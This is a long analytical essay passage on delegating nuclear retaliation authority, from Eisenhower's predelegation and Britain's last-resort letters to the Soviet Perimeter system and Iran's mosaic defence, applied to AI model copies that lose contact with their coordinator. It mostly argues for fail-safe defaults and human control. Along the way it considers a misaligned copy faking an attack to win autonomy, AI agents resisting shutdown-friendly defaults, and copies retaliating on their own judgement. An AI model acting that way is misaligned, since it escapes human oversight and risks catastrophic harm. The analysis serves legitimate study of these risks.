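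The December meeting also covered ability. Before turning to the instructions, Eisenhower approved a plan to disperse nuclear weapons to more bases. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said dispersal reduced control, but weapons held elsewhere might not reach the commanders in time. Eisenhower said he felt there was an increasing lack of control and asked for a very careful review of how the larger weapons were protected. So officers gained the means to act while the President was still arguing about when they should be allowed to use them.

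He finally approved the instructions in late 1959 and asked the Defense Department to brief the commanders so that they would be "of one mind" about the letter and the spirit. He trusted them not to exceed their orders. The instructions were still under revision in May 1960.

### A president killed or missing

By 1964 the instructions had the code name Furtherance. Four years later Johnson's advisers found a dangerous default in them. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record that Clark Clifford, the secretary of defense, told Johnson on 14 October that the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack came and the President was dead or could not be found. This applied even if the attack was accidental or only one of the two countries had taken part.

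Clifford recommended three changes. The response could be limited, and it could go to either country instead of both. Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. There would be two documents instead of one, the second summarizing agreements with allied governments about nuclear weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

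Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, asks why nobody had made the correction earlier, even though Robert McNamara, Clifford's predecessor, had spent years asking for more flexible war plans. The public documents do not explain why. One possible reason is that Bundy's 1964 summary described the authorised retaliation as an attack on the Soviet Union and did not mention China, so a president who relied on it would not have noticed the problem. The alliance between the two countries had also collapsed by then, but the orders still treated them as a single "Sino-Soviet" enemy. People usually find errors in ordinary orders when they try to carry them out, but an order of this kind is not carried out until the emergency it was written for.

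According to Feaver and Geers, the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of its predelegation in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any remains.

### A letter in a safe and a published law

British prime ministers delegate authority over nuclear weapons by letter. Gower (2019), a former submarine commander who later oversaw nuclear policy in the Ministry of Defence, describes the system in *United Kingdom*. Only the Prime Minister can order a launch, though in a crisis he or she may name deputies to take over the decision if the Prime Minister dies. Each new Prime Minister also writes to the commander of every missile submarine, giving a final instruction to follow if an attack has destroyed both the leadership and the means of sending orders. Forces News reports in *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* that the letters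 are handwritten and identical, and that each is kept in a safe inside another safe.

The captain may open the letter only after a long and complicated series of checks. The submarine has no permissive action links, which Gower attributes to the last-resort policy. It can act slowly because its missiles are normally at several days' notice and an enemy is unlikely to find it.

Unlike the American commanders, a British submarine captain does not know beforehand what the Prime Minister's letter will authorise him to do. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) repeats four options that the *Guardian* reported in 2016: retaliate, place the submarine under American command, sail to Australia, or use your own judgement. An order to retaliate leaves the captain to decide only whether Britain's command has been destroyed, while "use your own judgement"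 gives him the whole decision. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence told Pashby that it held no documents on the options, and that nobody keeps the old letters once they are replaced. Gower thinks the secrecy helps deterrence, since no enemy can rule out that the letter orders a strike. It also means that only the Prime Minister can check the wording for the kind of mistake that survived in Furtherance.

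North Korea published its instruction in a 2022 law. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the law leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to Kim Jong Un, with an exception. If an attack by hostile forces puts his command and control "in danger", a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. A Reuters analysis, carried by the Lincoln Daily News as *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, linked the clause to Kim's fear of an attack on the leadership.

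The trigger in this clause is much looser than the British or American ones. It requires only that the command system be in danger, so an attack that had failed or had only begun could satisfy it while Kim was alive and able to give orders. "Automatically" might refer to a machine, like Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering retaliation after the leadership's death, or to officers with standing orders. In another Reuters story, which the Lincoln Daily News ran as *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, analysts warned that if Kim delegated launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis, the risk of a catastrophic miscalculation would rise. The clause sets no expiry and no procedure for recall, and if these exist, they are in the secret plan.

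It is unclear whether North Korea has since strengthened the rule. *Pokud Kima zabijí, udeříme jadernými zbraněmi, hrozí KLDR*, a Czech report published by Lidovky.cz in May 2026, said the automatic strike was in a revised constitution. It also quoted the historian Andrei Lankov, who called the killing of Iran's leaders a wake-up call for Pyongyang. But the wording it gave for the rule is nearly the same as in the 2022 law, so the report may have confused the two texts. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) confirms that the constitution published in November strengthens Kim's authority over the nuclear forces, but this is separate from the automatic strike.

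### Iran in 2026

No state has had to use any of these nuclear arrangements. The best recent evidence on delegation comes from Iran, where human commanders fought with conventional missiles and drones.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign that killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) leader Mohammad Pakpour and many other senior figures. As RFE/RL reported in *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, the IRGC had prepared for this by giving each of Iran's 31 provinces its own headquarters and chain of command. Iranian officers call the system mosaic defence. On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were now "independent and somehow isolated" and acting on general instructions given in advance.

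Iran continued to retaliate, firing missiles and drones at Israel, American facilities across the Middle East and energy infrastructure in the Persian Gulf. On 9 March the Soufan Center, in *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), wrote that the strikes were continuing, though more slowly than at the start. This looks like delegation working as intended, but one would also expect sustained fire if command and control were still functioning, which is how Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies interpreted the barrages.

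In June 2025 Israel killed many of Iran's commanders in the first 48 hours of a twelve-day war, and Iran's missile salvos became smaller and less coordinated as the fighting went on. Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, think the loss of commanders and the destruction of launchers both contributed to this. They argue that Iran announced its doctrine of mosaic defence in 2005 but put it into effect only in 2026. The 2025 attack came as a surprise, whereas an American military build-up gave Iran time to plan in 2026. If they are right, announcing the doctrine did little to help units that had not received usable instructions before the 2025 attack. But the two wars differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of delegation.

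The drawbacks appeared just as quickly. Iranian fire hit Oman, which had mediated between Iran and the United States. According to the Soufan Center, Araghchi called this a mistake by autonomous units that could not be reached directly. Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian missile on 4 March, and the next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of launching drones at an airport. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both claims.

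A second dispute concerned strikes on US Navy vessels on 7 July, which Washington considered a violation of the memorandum of understanding it had signed with Iran. According to AGSI's *Who Authorized Iranian Strikes Against U.S. Vessels?*, a review of the Iranian press from October, a *New York Times* article had left Tehran the option of blaming a rogue action. The IRGC's spokesman, Hossein Mohebi, rejected that option. He said that no one could ignore the chain of command, and that the strikes were a response to an American breach of the agreement over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later the Tehran cleric Ahmad Khatami attributed the strikes to a combatant who saw three ships on a forbidden route "and struck them".

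These statements can both be true. If the IRGC had told its units in advance to fire at ships on that route, the combatant would have obeyed the chain of command without anyone in Tehran having ordered that particular strike. He might also have misjudged where the ships were, or ignored an order to hold back, and his superiors then chose to defend him. The sailors under fire cannot tell these cases apart, and the official explanation does little to show which one occurred, because governments have their own reasons for what they admit. Iran needed Oman's goodwill, so it had good reason to disown the attack on Oman. It also had good reason to claim responsibility for the attack on American ships, since the alternative was to admit that it had lost control of its missiles.

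Outsiders would face a worse version of this problem with AI copies. The victim might be able to tell from logs whether a copy had followed its instructions, misread the situation or departed from them, but would have to trust the attacker to supply accurate logs. A government can dismiss an officer who fired by mistake, which gives others some evidence of its intentions. Shutting down one copy would not reassure them, because the remaining copies would still be running on the same weights and instructions.

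### The argument for delegating to copies

The case for giving AI copies a standing permission to retaliate would extend the nuclear argument roughly as follows:

1. If cutting off the coordinator prevents retaliation, an attacker has a reason to strike the coordinator first.
2. If the copies already have the authority and the ability to retaliate, the attacker gains nothing by cutting the coordinator off.
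3. Copies of one model will follow their instructions uniformly, so delegating to them is safer than delegating to officers.

A coordinator who wants to prevent an attack should therefore delegate to the copies before contact is lost.

Recent strikes on Iran leave little doubt that modern forces can find and kill a country's leaders, and will sometimes try. Israel targeted Iran's commanders at the start of the war in 2025, and the joint campaign killed the Supreme Leader in 2026. But Iran was conventionally armed, and an attacker facing nuclear retaliation would need far more confidence before trying the same.

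The claim that delegation removes the attacker's gain is much weaker. Mosaic defence was public knowledge for two decades and did not protect Khamenei. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that decentralized units are harder to find and finish off but have less impact, because they won't achieve critical mass. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that decapitation is worth 20 to an attacker and that full retaliation would do it 100 in damage. If a decapitated force has a 10 per cent chance of responding, the expected damage is 10 and the attack is worthwhile. Delegation that raises the chance to 70 per cent raises the expected damage to 70, which should deter the attack. But if the scattered units could do only a quarter of the damage, the expected damage falls to 17.5 and the attack is worthwhile again. Copies with good shared plans might lose less through isolation than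 Iranian brigades did, but any plan that needs them to coordinate during the attack would make them depend on communications again.

An enemy also has to know about delegation to be deterred by it. Johnson told voters in 1964 that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons, although Bundy warned him that this was inaccurate. Burr dates the first public references to the instructions to the early 1980s. The instructions may have helped with the "always" side of the problem, but Moscow could only guess at them. Feaver and Geers see no easy solution, because revealing some of the rules helps deterrence, but revealing too much shows an enemy how to defeat them.

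The remaining claim, uniformity, is the only one specific to AI. Eisenhower had to have his commanders briefed and hope they would think alike. A coordinator could instead test a copy on the cases of the torpedoed carrier and the *Panay*, and rewrite the instructions if its answers were bad. This is an advantage over a sealed letter that only its writer has read.

But it does not make the instructions complete. The China problem in Furtherance survived years of review by intelligent people with every reason to look for it. Copies that followed those orders faithfully would all have attacked China. If the coordinator instead asks the copies to apply the spirit of loosely written instructions, it has delegated the decision to them, like a Prime Minister who writes "use your own judgement". Feaver and Geers write that human commanders face the same dilemma, because conditions need some flexibility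 to work in scenarios that planners can only dimly imagine, but nobody wants much room for interpretation with nuclear weapons.

The argument also leaves out how urgent the act is. Feaver and Geers find a much stronger case for nuclear predelegation when the weapons are defensive, such as missiles that shoot down bombers, because these work only within a very short time and a wrongful use may do less harm. A force that can survive an attack has less need to retaliate quickly. The British submarine can wait for days while its captain checks whether anyone is left to ask. An AI copy that could last as long would have little justification for acting within minutes. A coordinator could also delegate the power to block an intruder or disconnect a network without delegating the power to retaliate.

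### Stopping a copy that cannot hear

Suppose the leaders survive, or successors take over, and they agree a ceasefire. Feaver and Geers write that, in theory, delegated authority returns to the president as soon as reliable communication does, but they expect this to be difficult in practice during a fast-moving crisis. A unit that is still out of contact keeps its authority. The American permission, for example, lasted until a commander could reach the President, so a commander who could not reach him would have kept it after the war had ended.

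A ceasefire becomes harder to achieve as the number of units grows, because it can fail if even one misses the stop order, whereas retaliation may succeed if only a few units get through. If a stop order has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each of 20 isolated copies, and the links fail independently, the chance that all 20 receive it is only about 12 per cent. On average, two will carry on. Raising the chance for each copy to 99 per cent still leaves an 18 per cent risk that at least one misses the order.

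The sender may not know which units have received a message. A British missile submarine on patrol listens but does not normally transmit, because a signal could give away its position, and Gower says that any system requiring it to reply would be intolerable. Copies hiding from an attacker would have the same reason to stay silent. The coordinator could then announce a ceasefire but could not promise that all its copies would observe it, and the enemy might see a strike by a copy that missed the message as bad faith.

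Hearing the order may not be enough either. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting on a Philippine island until 1974 because he thought the leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War were enemy forgeries. He stopped when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. His suspicion was reasonable, since an enemy had reason to forge an order to surrender. A copy told to resist forged orders could likewise reject a genuine one. Cryptographic signatures would help, provided the key had survived the attack and the copy could be sure who now held it.

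An expiry date ends delegated authority without a message. The coordinator could grant authority for 48 hours at a time, after which a copy that had received no renewal would have to stop, whatever it believed about the war. This requires only a working clock and a copy that respects the limit. But an attacker who knew the limit could jam communications for two days and then face no delegated retaliation. If Iran's units had worked under such a rule and lost contact on 28 February, they would have stopped firing by 2 March. A 30-day limit would have let them fight on, but a unit that missed a ceasefire in the first week could then have kept firing for three more weeks.

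## What a copy does by default when contact is lost

The designer of a retaliatory force has to decide in advance what an isolated copy does if no order arrives. Loss of contact leads to inaction under a *fail-safe* default and towards retaliation under a *fail-deadly* one. Engineers used the word "fail-safe" long before nuclear strategists did. In a train's air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train.

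For a retaliator, "safe" only means it will not attack. People may still get hurt, since an air-defence battery that does nothing after losing contact could let a bomber through.

Most real systems mix the two defaults. The captain of an isolated British missile submarine eventually follows the Prime Minister's letter, which may tell him to fire or not to fire. In the United States around 1960, silence from Washington was one of the conditions that allowed a senior commander to retaliate, but his bomber crews returned home if they heard nothing.

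### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s Strategic Air Command wanted to get its bombers off the ground at the first warning, without starting a war if the warning was false. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, including Wohlstetter, had proposed a solution that the Air Force called Fail Safe and later Positive Control. Crews flew towards the Soviet Union as far as a set point outside its airspace. They went on only if they received a valid coded order, and if they heard nothing they turned back. (Despite the later name, this was mostly negative control.)

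Suppose that 100 bombers take off on a false alarm and that each radio has a 95 per cent chance of working. Under the Fail Safe rule, crews turn back unless they receive an order to attack. Nobody sends one, so all 100 turn back, whether or not their radios work. If the rule were instead to attack unless recalled, five crews on average would miss the recall and fly on, and the chance of all 100 hearing it would be less than 1 per cent. In a real war, the Fail Safe rule would mean that about five of the 100 crews missed the attack order and turned back, which the force could tolerate. But if the enemy jammed every radio, the whole force would turn back.

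The procedure became public in April 1958, and the Soviet Union raised it at the United Nations Security Council. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that if Soviet bombers made similar flights, each fleet might mistake the other's approach for an attack. His concern was reasonable, because Soviet radar could show that bombers were approaching but not that a rule would turn them back.

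### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the best-known system with a fail-deadly element. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* dates its entry into service to 1985 and summarises an interview that Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces and General Staff, gave to *Wired* magazine. Its official name was Perimeter, though many writers call it Dead Hand. Combining Yarynich's account with that of Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, the sequence ran roughly as follows:

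1. In a crisis, senior leaders switched the system on. Until then it could not order a launch.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using ground tremors, light and air pressure.
3. If the sensors found such signs, the system checked its links to the General Staff. If the links worked, it waited, reportedly for between 15 minutes and an hour, and then shut down, because leaders who were still alive could decide for themselves.
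4. If the links were dead, the power to launch passed to duty officers in a protected bunker. Beudot puts their number at three.
5. If the officers went ahead, command missiles would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which could then take off even if their own crews were dead.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart, but did not understand that it was watching a test of the last step. Blair (1993) later identified the launches as an exercise of the system.

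The main dispute is over how much of this was automatic. When Blair publicised Perimeter in 1993, he described thousands of warheads that could be launched "automatically" if the top commanders were dead or neutralised. According to Yarynich, people made the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), likewise found that Soviet officials had considered and rejected a fully automatic system. The accounts are partly compatible, because once the duty officers had acted, the last step was automatic and bypassed the missile crews. But no outsider has inspected the system, and much of the evidence comes from a few Soviet veterans remembering events decades later.

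Its current state is also uncertain. Blair told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that he saw no reason to believe Russia had shut it down. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty, but he had an obvious interest in being believed.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter the United States. *Wired*'s sources, whom WarfareSims quotes in *Perimeter, again*, said that the Soviets had built it to restrain themselves. On this view, leaders who were sure that a partly fail-deadly backup could hit back later would have less reason to launch on the first warning. Blair gave ABC News the same explanation.

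The duty officers in the fourth step were the only people involved after the leaders had switched the system on. If AI copies replaced them, the system would look much the same on a diagram, but a machine would decide whether the evidence justified a launch.

### The American rule on lost communications

The United States once had an explicit rule for conventional weapons that lost contact with their operators. In 2012 the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has selected, and the directive required designers to ensure that those on drones and other unmanned platforms would not start choosing their own targets if communications failed. This fail-safe was limited, because a weapon could still attack a target that an operator had already picked.

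The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains this rule. It instead requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended or, if it cannot, to break off or get further input from an operator. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon with no bounds in time and geography. He also notes that tests and procedures once had to "ensure" such behaviour and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it.

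The definitions preserve part of the old rule. A drone that began choosing targets after losing contact would count as having an autonomous mode, so for most uses three senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before fielding. Once approved, it could keep choosing targets after losing contact, as long as it stayed within its limits.

The 2023 text also contains an official statement of the always/never problem. It says designers should minimise failures, which it defines to include degraded communications, jamming and spoofing, but that doing so "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

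The directive does not apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, where AI copies could retaliate most easily because they would need no vehicle or warhead. A military counter-attack by software agents would therefore need a lost-contact rule from another source.

This policy may be about to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*). The memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). In July, Tan was still arguing about what the update should contain (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September with no public sign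 of a new text, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

Mondaq reports that the memorandum also requires contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that national security agencies use. Many commercial models run on their developer's servers and stop working if the developer withdraws access. This is a kind of fail-safe default, though nobody chose it for that reason. Removing it would eliminate one way for an attacker to stop the copies, but also one way for the developer to stop them if they malfunctioned.

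### How much silence proves

A copy that hears nothing from its coordinator has some evidence of an attack, but usually not much. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the chance of an ordinary outage is 1 in 1,000, and 90 per cent of attacks would silence the coordinator. Ten million days would include, on average, 100 attacks, 90 of them with silence, and 10,000 outages. Only 90 of the 10,090 silences, or about 0.9 per cent, would come from attacks.

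The copy might also have a sensor that detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the sensor's errors are unrelated to the outages, it will go off in 81 of the 90 silent attacks and in one of the 10,000 outages. When silence and an alarm come together, the chance of an attack is 81 out of 82, or about 99 per cent. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,000, because it is 9,000 times as likely in an attack as in an outage.

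This impressive result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. A power failure, a solar storm or a faulty software update might cut the link and disturb the sensor at the same time. False alarms would then be more common during outages than on other days:

| Chance of a false alarm during an outage | False alarms in 10,000 outages | Chance that silence plus an alarm means an attack |
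|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 7% |

If just one outage in 100 has a cause that also sets off the sensor, a copy that was almost certain of an attack should think it slightly less likely than not. An attacker who damaged the sensor would weaken the inference much less. If the sensor caught only half of the silent attacks, and its errors were otherwise independent, the probability of an attack when it goes off would still be about 98 per cent.

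Testing could not easily show which row of the table applies. With one outage every 1,000 days, engineers would wait about 27,000 years to see 10,000 outages. They could simulate outages, but only the kinds they had thought of. Adding copies would not help either, because a thousand copies reading one sensor have no more evidence about the attack than a single copy. The table also covers only accidents, not an enemy who causes the silence and fakes the alarm at the same time.

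The result also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of attack might rise to 1 in 1,000. Silence alone would then mean an attack 47 per cent of the time. But outages also become more common in a crisis, because people move command posts, overload networks and jam one another's radios. If attacks and outages both became ten times as likely, silence would mean an attack no more often than in peacetime. Isolated copies could easily disagree about how likely an attack was, depending on how tense things looked when each last had news.

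### How sure a copy would have to be

Even a correct probability does not decide the matter, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that an attack has occurred, L1 the loss from wrongful retaliation and L2 the loss from wrongful inaction. If the copy retaliates, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L1. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L2. Retaliation has the lower expected loss only if

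p > L1/(L1 + L2).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if wrongful retaliation is nine times as bad as the other mistake, and to 99 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. At the 99 per cent threshold, even the copy with the perfectly independent sensor should not retaliate, because it is only 98.8 per cent sure.

L1 is probably much larger than L2 for nuclear weapons. Wrongful retaliation would start a nuclear war between two intact countries, and the victim would probably respond in kind. If the attack was real, much of the loss has already happened and the copy cannot undo it.

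It's much harder to say how large L2 is. The threat of retaliation is valuable before an attack because it may prevent one. Once the attack has happened, that value is gone. Someone who thinks L2 is still large might say that retaliation could destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired, that it could deter other countries later, or that the enemy deserves it. Someone who thinks L2 is close to zero would reply that retaliation mostly kills people who had no part in the decision to attack. If L2 is zero, the threshold is 100 per cent and the copy should never retaliate. If retaliation would make things worse even after a real attack, L2 is negative and no amount of evidence would justify retaliating.

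The person who writes the rule beforehand and the copy that applies it later can therefore reach different thresholds even if they agree on all the facts. Whether it could be rational to carry out the threat anyway is a separate problem. L2 is easier for a firm defending its network, because the firm can still stop an intruder who is still copying files.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

One of the best-known false alarms of the Cold War shows how sensor-based triggers can go wrong in practice. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon all showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles. Somebody had fed data from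 a simulated attack into the live warning system. The sensors were working correctly, and the agreement between command posts was not evidence of an attack because one computer system supplied them all.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he doubted the new satellites. Ground radar showed nothing, although it would not have picked up real missiles until later. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

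Petrov's report spared the Soviet leadership from having to judge the alarm in a few minutes. The alarm came less than four weeks after the Soviet air force shot down a South Korean airliner, when the Soviet and American governments were deeply suspicious of each other. The evidence doesn't establish that he prevented a nuclear war, as some popular accounts claim, because he had no power to launch anything and his superiors might well have rejected the alarm too.

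Neither alarm would have met Perimeter's conditions. The leaders on both sides were alive and in contact with their forces, and Perimeter's sensors detected explosions, not launches. A trigger that requires both silence and explosions is much better protected against false alarms than one that relies on launch warnings. But nobody's estimate of the false-alarm rate would have included a training exercise on the live screens or an unlucky alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. The 1-in-10,000 error rate of the sensor in the worked example has the same limitation, because it was measured under known conditions.

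A copy could have been taught Petrov's argument about the five missiles, and might even have applied it more consistently than a tired officer. It matters more whether the copy would have looked for a reason to distrust the alarm when its instructions treated the alarm as reliable, and the historical cases can't show whether software would do that.

These alarms also help to weigh the claim that a backup like Perimeter reduces the risk of war. Suppose that a serious false alarm reaches the leaders once every ten years, and that they would launch by mistake in 1 in 100 such alarms without a backup and 1 in 1,000 with one. The backup then removes a risk of 9 in 10,000 per year. If it ran all the time, with the independent sensor above and officers who always obeyed it, its own false triggers would add less than 1 in 10,000, so it would be worth having. But if one outage in 100 also set off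 the sensor, the backup would add about 36 in 10,000, four times the risk it removed. The requirement that leaders switch Perimeter on first is therefore a serious protection. If they switched it on for only three days a year, the added risk would fall to about 0.3 in 10,000, although outages would be unusually likely on those days.

### Waiting, limited responses and permissions that expire

The simplest default between immediate retaliation and permanent inaction is to wait. An hour's delay would have been long enough to expose both famous false alarms, because no warheads would have landed by then.

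Waiting also makes silence stronger evidence of an attack, since most ordinary outages end. In the worked example, suppose that one outage in 100 lasts longer than a day, but the silence after a real attack continues. After a day, 100 outages and 90 attacks remain, so the chance of an attack has risen from 0.9 to 47 per cent without any sensor data. If only one outage in 1,000 lasts longer than a week, the chance reaches 90 per cent after a week. These figures depend on records of outages in ordinary times, which probably don't capture the unusual causes of the longest outages.

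Copies in a data centre could not wait as long as a submarine can, because they might lose power or hardware within hours. They would therefore be under pressure to act quickly, which makes false alarms dangerous.

Another option is to let an isolated copy take only limited actions. The threshold formula supports this, because each action has its own L1 and L2. Suppose the loss from needlessly disconnecting a network is 1 unit and the loss from failing to disconnect it during an attack is 200. The threshold is then about 0.5 per cent. Silence alone implies a 0.9 per cent chance of an attack, which is enough to justify disconnecting but far too low to justify a counter-attack. A copy could sensibly require much less evidence for protective actions than for harmful ones.

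Limited retaliation is less attractive than limited defence. If launched by mistake, a single missile or an attack on one computer network does less damage than full retaliation would, but the victim may take it for the start of something larger. Isolated copies also cannot coordinate their restraint, so a hundred small attacks, one from each copy, could add up to a large one.

An expiring permission is fail-deadly for a fixed period and fail-safe afterwards, though an attacker can still jam communications until the permission expires. For copies, it would be better if the ability to act expired too, not only the authority. If a copy holds a credential that the weapon rejects after a certain date, nobody has to trust the copy to obey the deadline or keep an accurate clock.

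### The case for doing nothing

One of the strongest reasons for keeping AI copies fail-safe and under human control is that their evidence of an attack could be much weaker than it looks. If the warning signs share a hidden common cause, an attack that seems nearly certain could be only about as likely as not. Copies that retaliated by mistake would start the war themselves, and even if the attack were real, it would be unclear what their retaliation achieved.

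A fail-deadly rule would also make it dangerous to switch the coordinator off. Engineers might do so for maintenance, a court might order it, or a developer might do it because the system was misbehaving. In each case the copies would lose contact, as they would after an attack, and with a badly chosen sensor they could mistake ordinary safety work for one. When some outside process stopped all the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack at once in July 2026, the surviving agents had no rule that treated this as aggression.

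A fail-deadly default also creates a bad incentive, because it gives copies more freedom when nobody can supervise them. A copy whose training left it with aims its developers did not intend could get that freedom by breaking its own link and reporting an attack. It would gain nothing by doing this under a fail-safe default. A fail-safe default is also easier to check, since testers can cut the link and see if the copy stops.

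Several governments have publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month a US defence law set a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public commitment by then.

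A later government could abandon these policy statements, and other countries have no obvious way to verify them. They also leave room for interpretation. A copy that launched by itself after losing contact would clearly not keep humans in control, but a system that gave three isolated officers ten minutes to approve a machine's conclusion arguably would.

Policy on conventional weapons is less settled. The Pentagon told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). But in the targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026, it envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Pentagon has also told its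 suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Neither statement concerns nuclear weapons. However, people need a working link to monitor a system and stop it, so losing contact would leave the system acting autonomously with no one monitoring it.

The main objection to a fail-safe default is that it rewards decapitation, especially because jamming is much cheaper than destroying a whole force. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a related argument about the American arsenal in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They thought faster and stealthier weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond, and proposed that the United States consider an automated system, possibly based on AI, to carry out responses chosen in advance.

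The objection is serious if the copies are the only means of retaliation, but nuclear states have others. They can keep submarines at sea and invest in command links that last for days, as Blair wanted, so that people can decide with better information. A fail-safe AI system does not weaken that deterrent as long as the people running the nuclear forces do not come to depend on the AI for warning or communications. Fail-deadly copies would add most to deterrence in a state whose other forces could not survive an attack. But such a state is also likely to have the poorest sensors and the least reliable links, so its copies would be the most likely to retaliate by mistake.

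AI agents that threatened retaliation on their own behalf might have no submarines or people in reserve to carry it out. With a fail-safe default, cutting off their coordinator would then end the threat. The people trying to shut the agents down would want this default for that reason, and the agents would be unlikely to choose it for the same reason.

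## Whether an isolated copy would carry out the threat

An isolated copy might have a fail-deadly rule, a working weapon and good evidence of an attack, and still not strike. By then the threat has already failed to deter the attack, and retaliation would do a great deal of new harm without restoring what the attacker destroyed. A copy that weighed only future consequences might therefore do nothing. (In the threshold formula, it would put the loss from wrongful inaction at zero or below.) An attacker who worked this out beforehand would have little to fear from the threat.

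The puzzle is older than AI. Philosophers argued about it in the 1970s and 1980s with presidents and missile officers in mind.

### Intending what it would be wrong to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail because leaks or espionage would reveal it to the enemy, so the nation must intend to strike back. But it knows that if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians, and the fallout might destroy the human race.

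Kavka argued that the nation should form the intention all the same. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but this one also influences the enemy, and if it deters the enemy, the act never happens. Forming it is right because it will very probably prevent a disaster, even though carrying it out would be wrong. He thought few real situations would fit this description exactly, since bluffing is usually a promising option.

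Kavka then noticed that a good and rational agent could not form the intention just by resolving to, because nobody can sincerely plan to do something while knowing that there will be conclusive reasons against it. The agent would have to change his own values, for example through a re-education programme that left him preferring revenge to protecting innocent people. Alternatively, he could hand the decision to people known to want revenge, or to a machine programmed to retaliate.

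The re-education programme is a practical possibility for AI copies, because developers routinely change a model's behaviour by training it further. Bluffing might also be harder for copies than for a government. An attacker who stole the weights could run its own copy, show it a convincing simulation of an attack and see whether it struck back, which nobody can do with a president. If the attacker could run this test, only a real disposition to retaliate would deter it, as in Kavka's example.

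### Gauthier's plan and Lewis's reply

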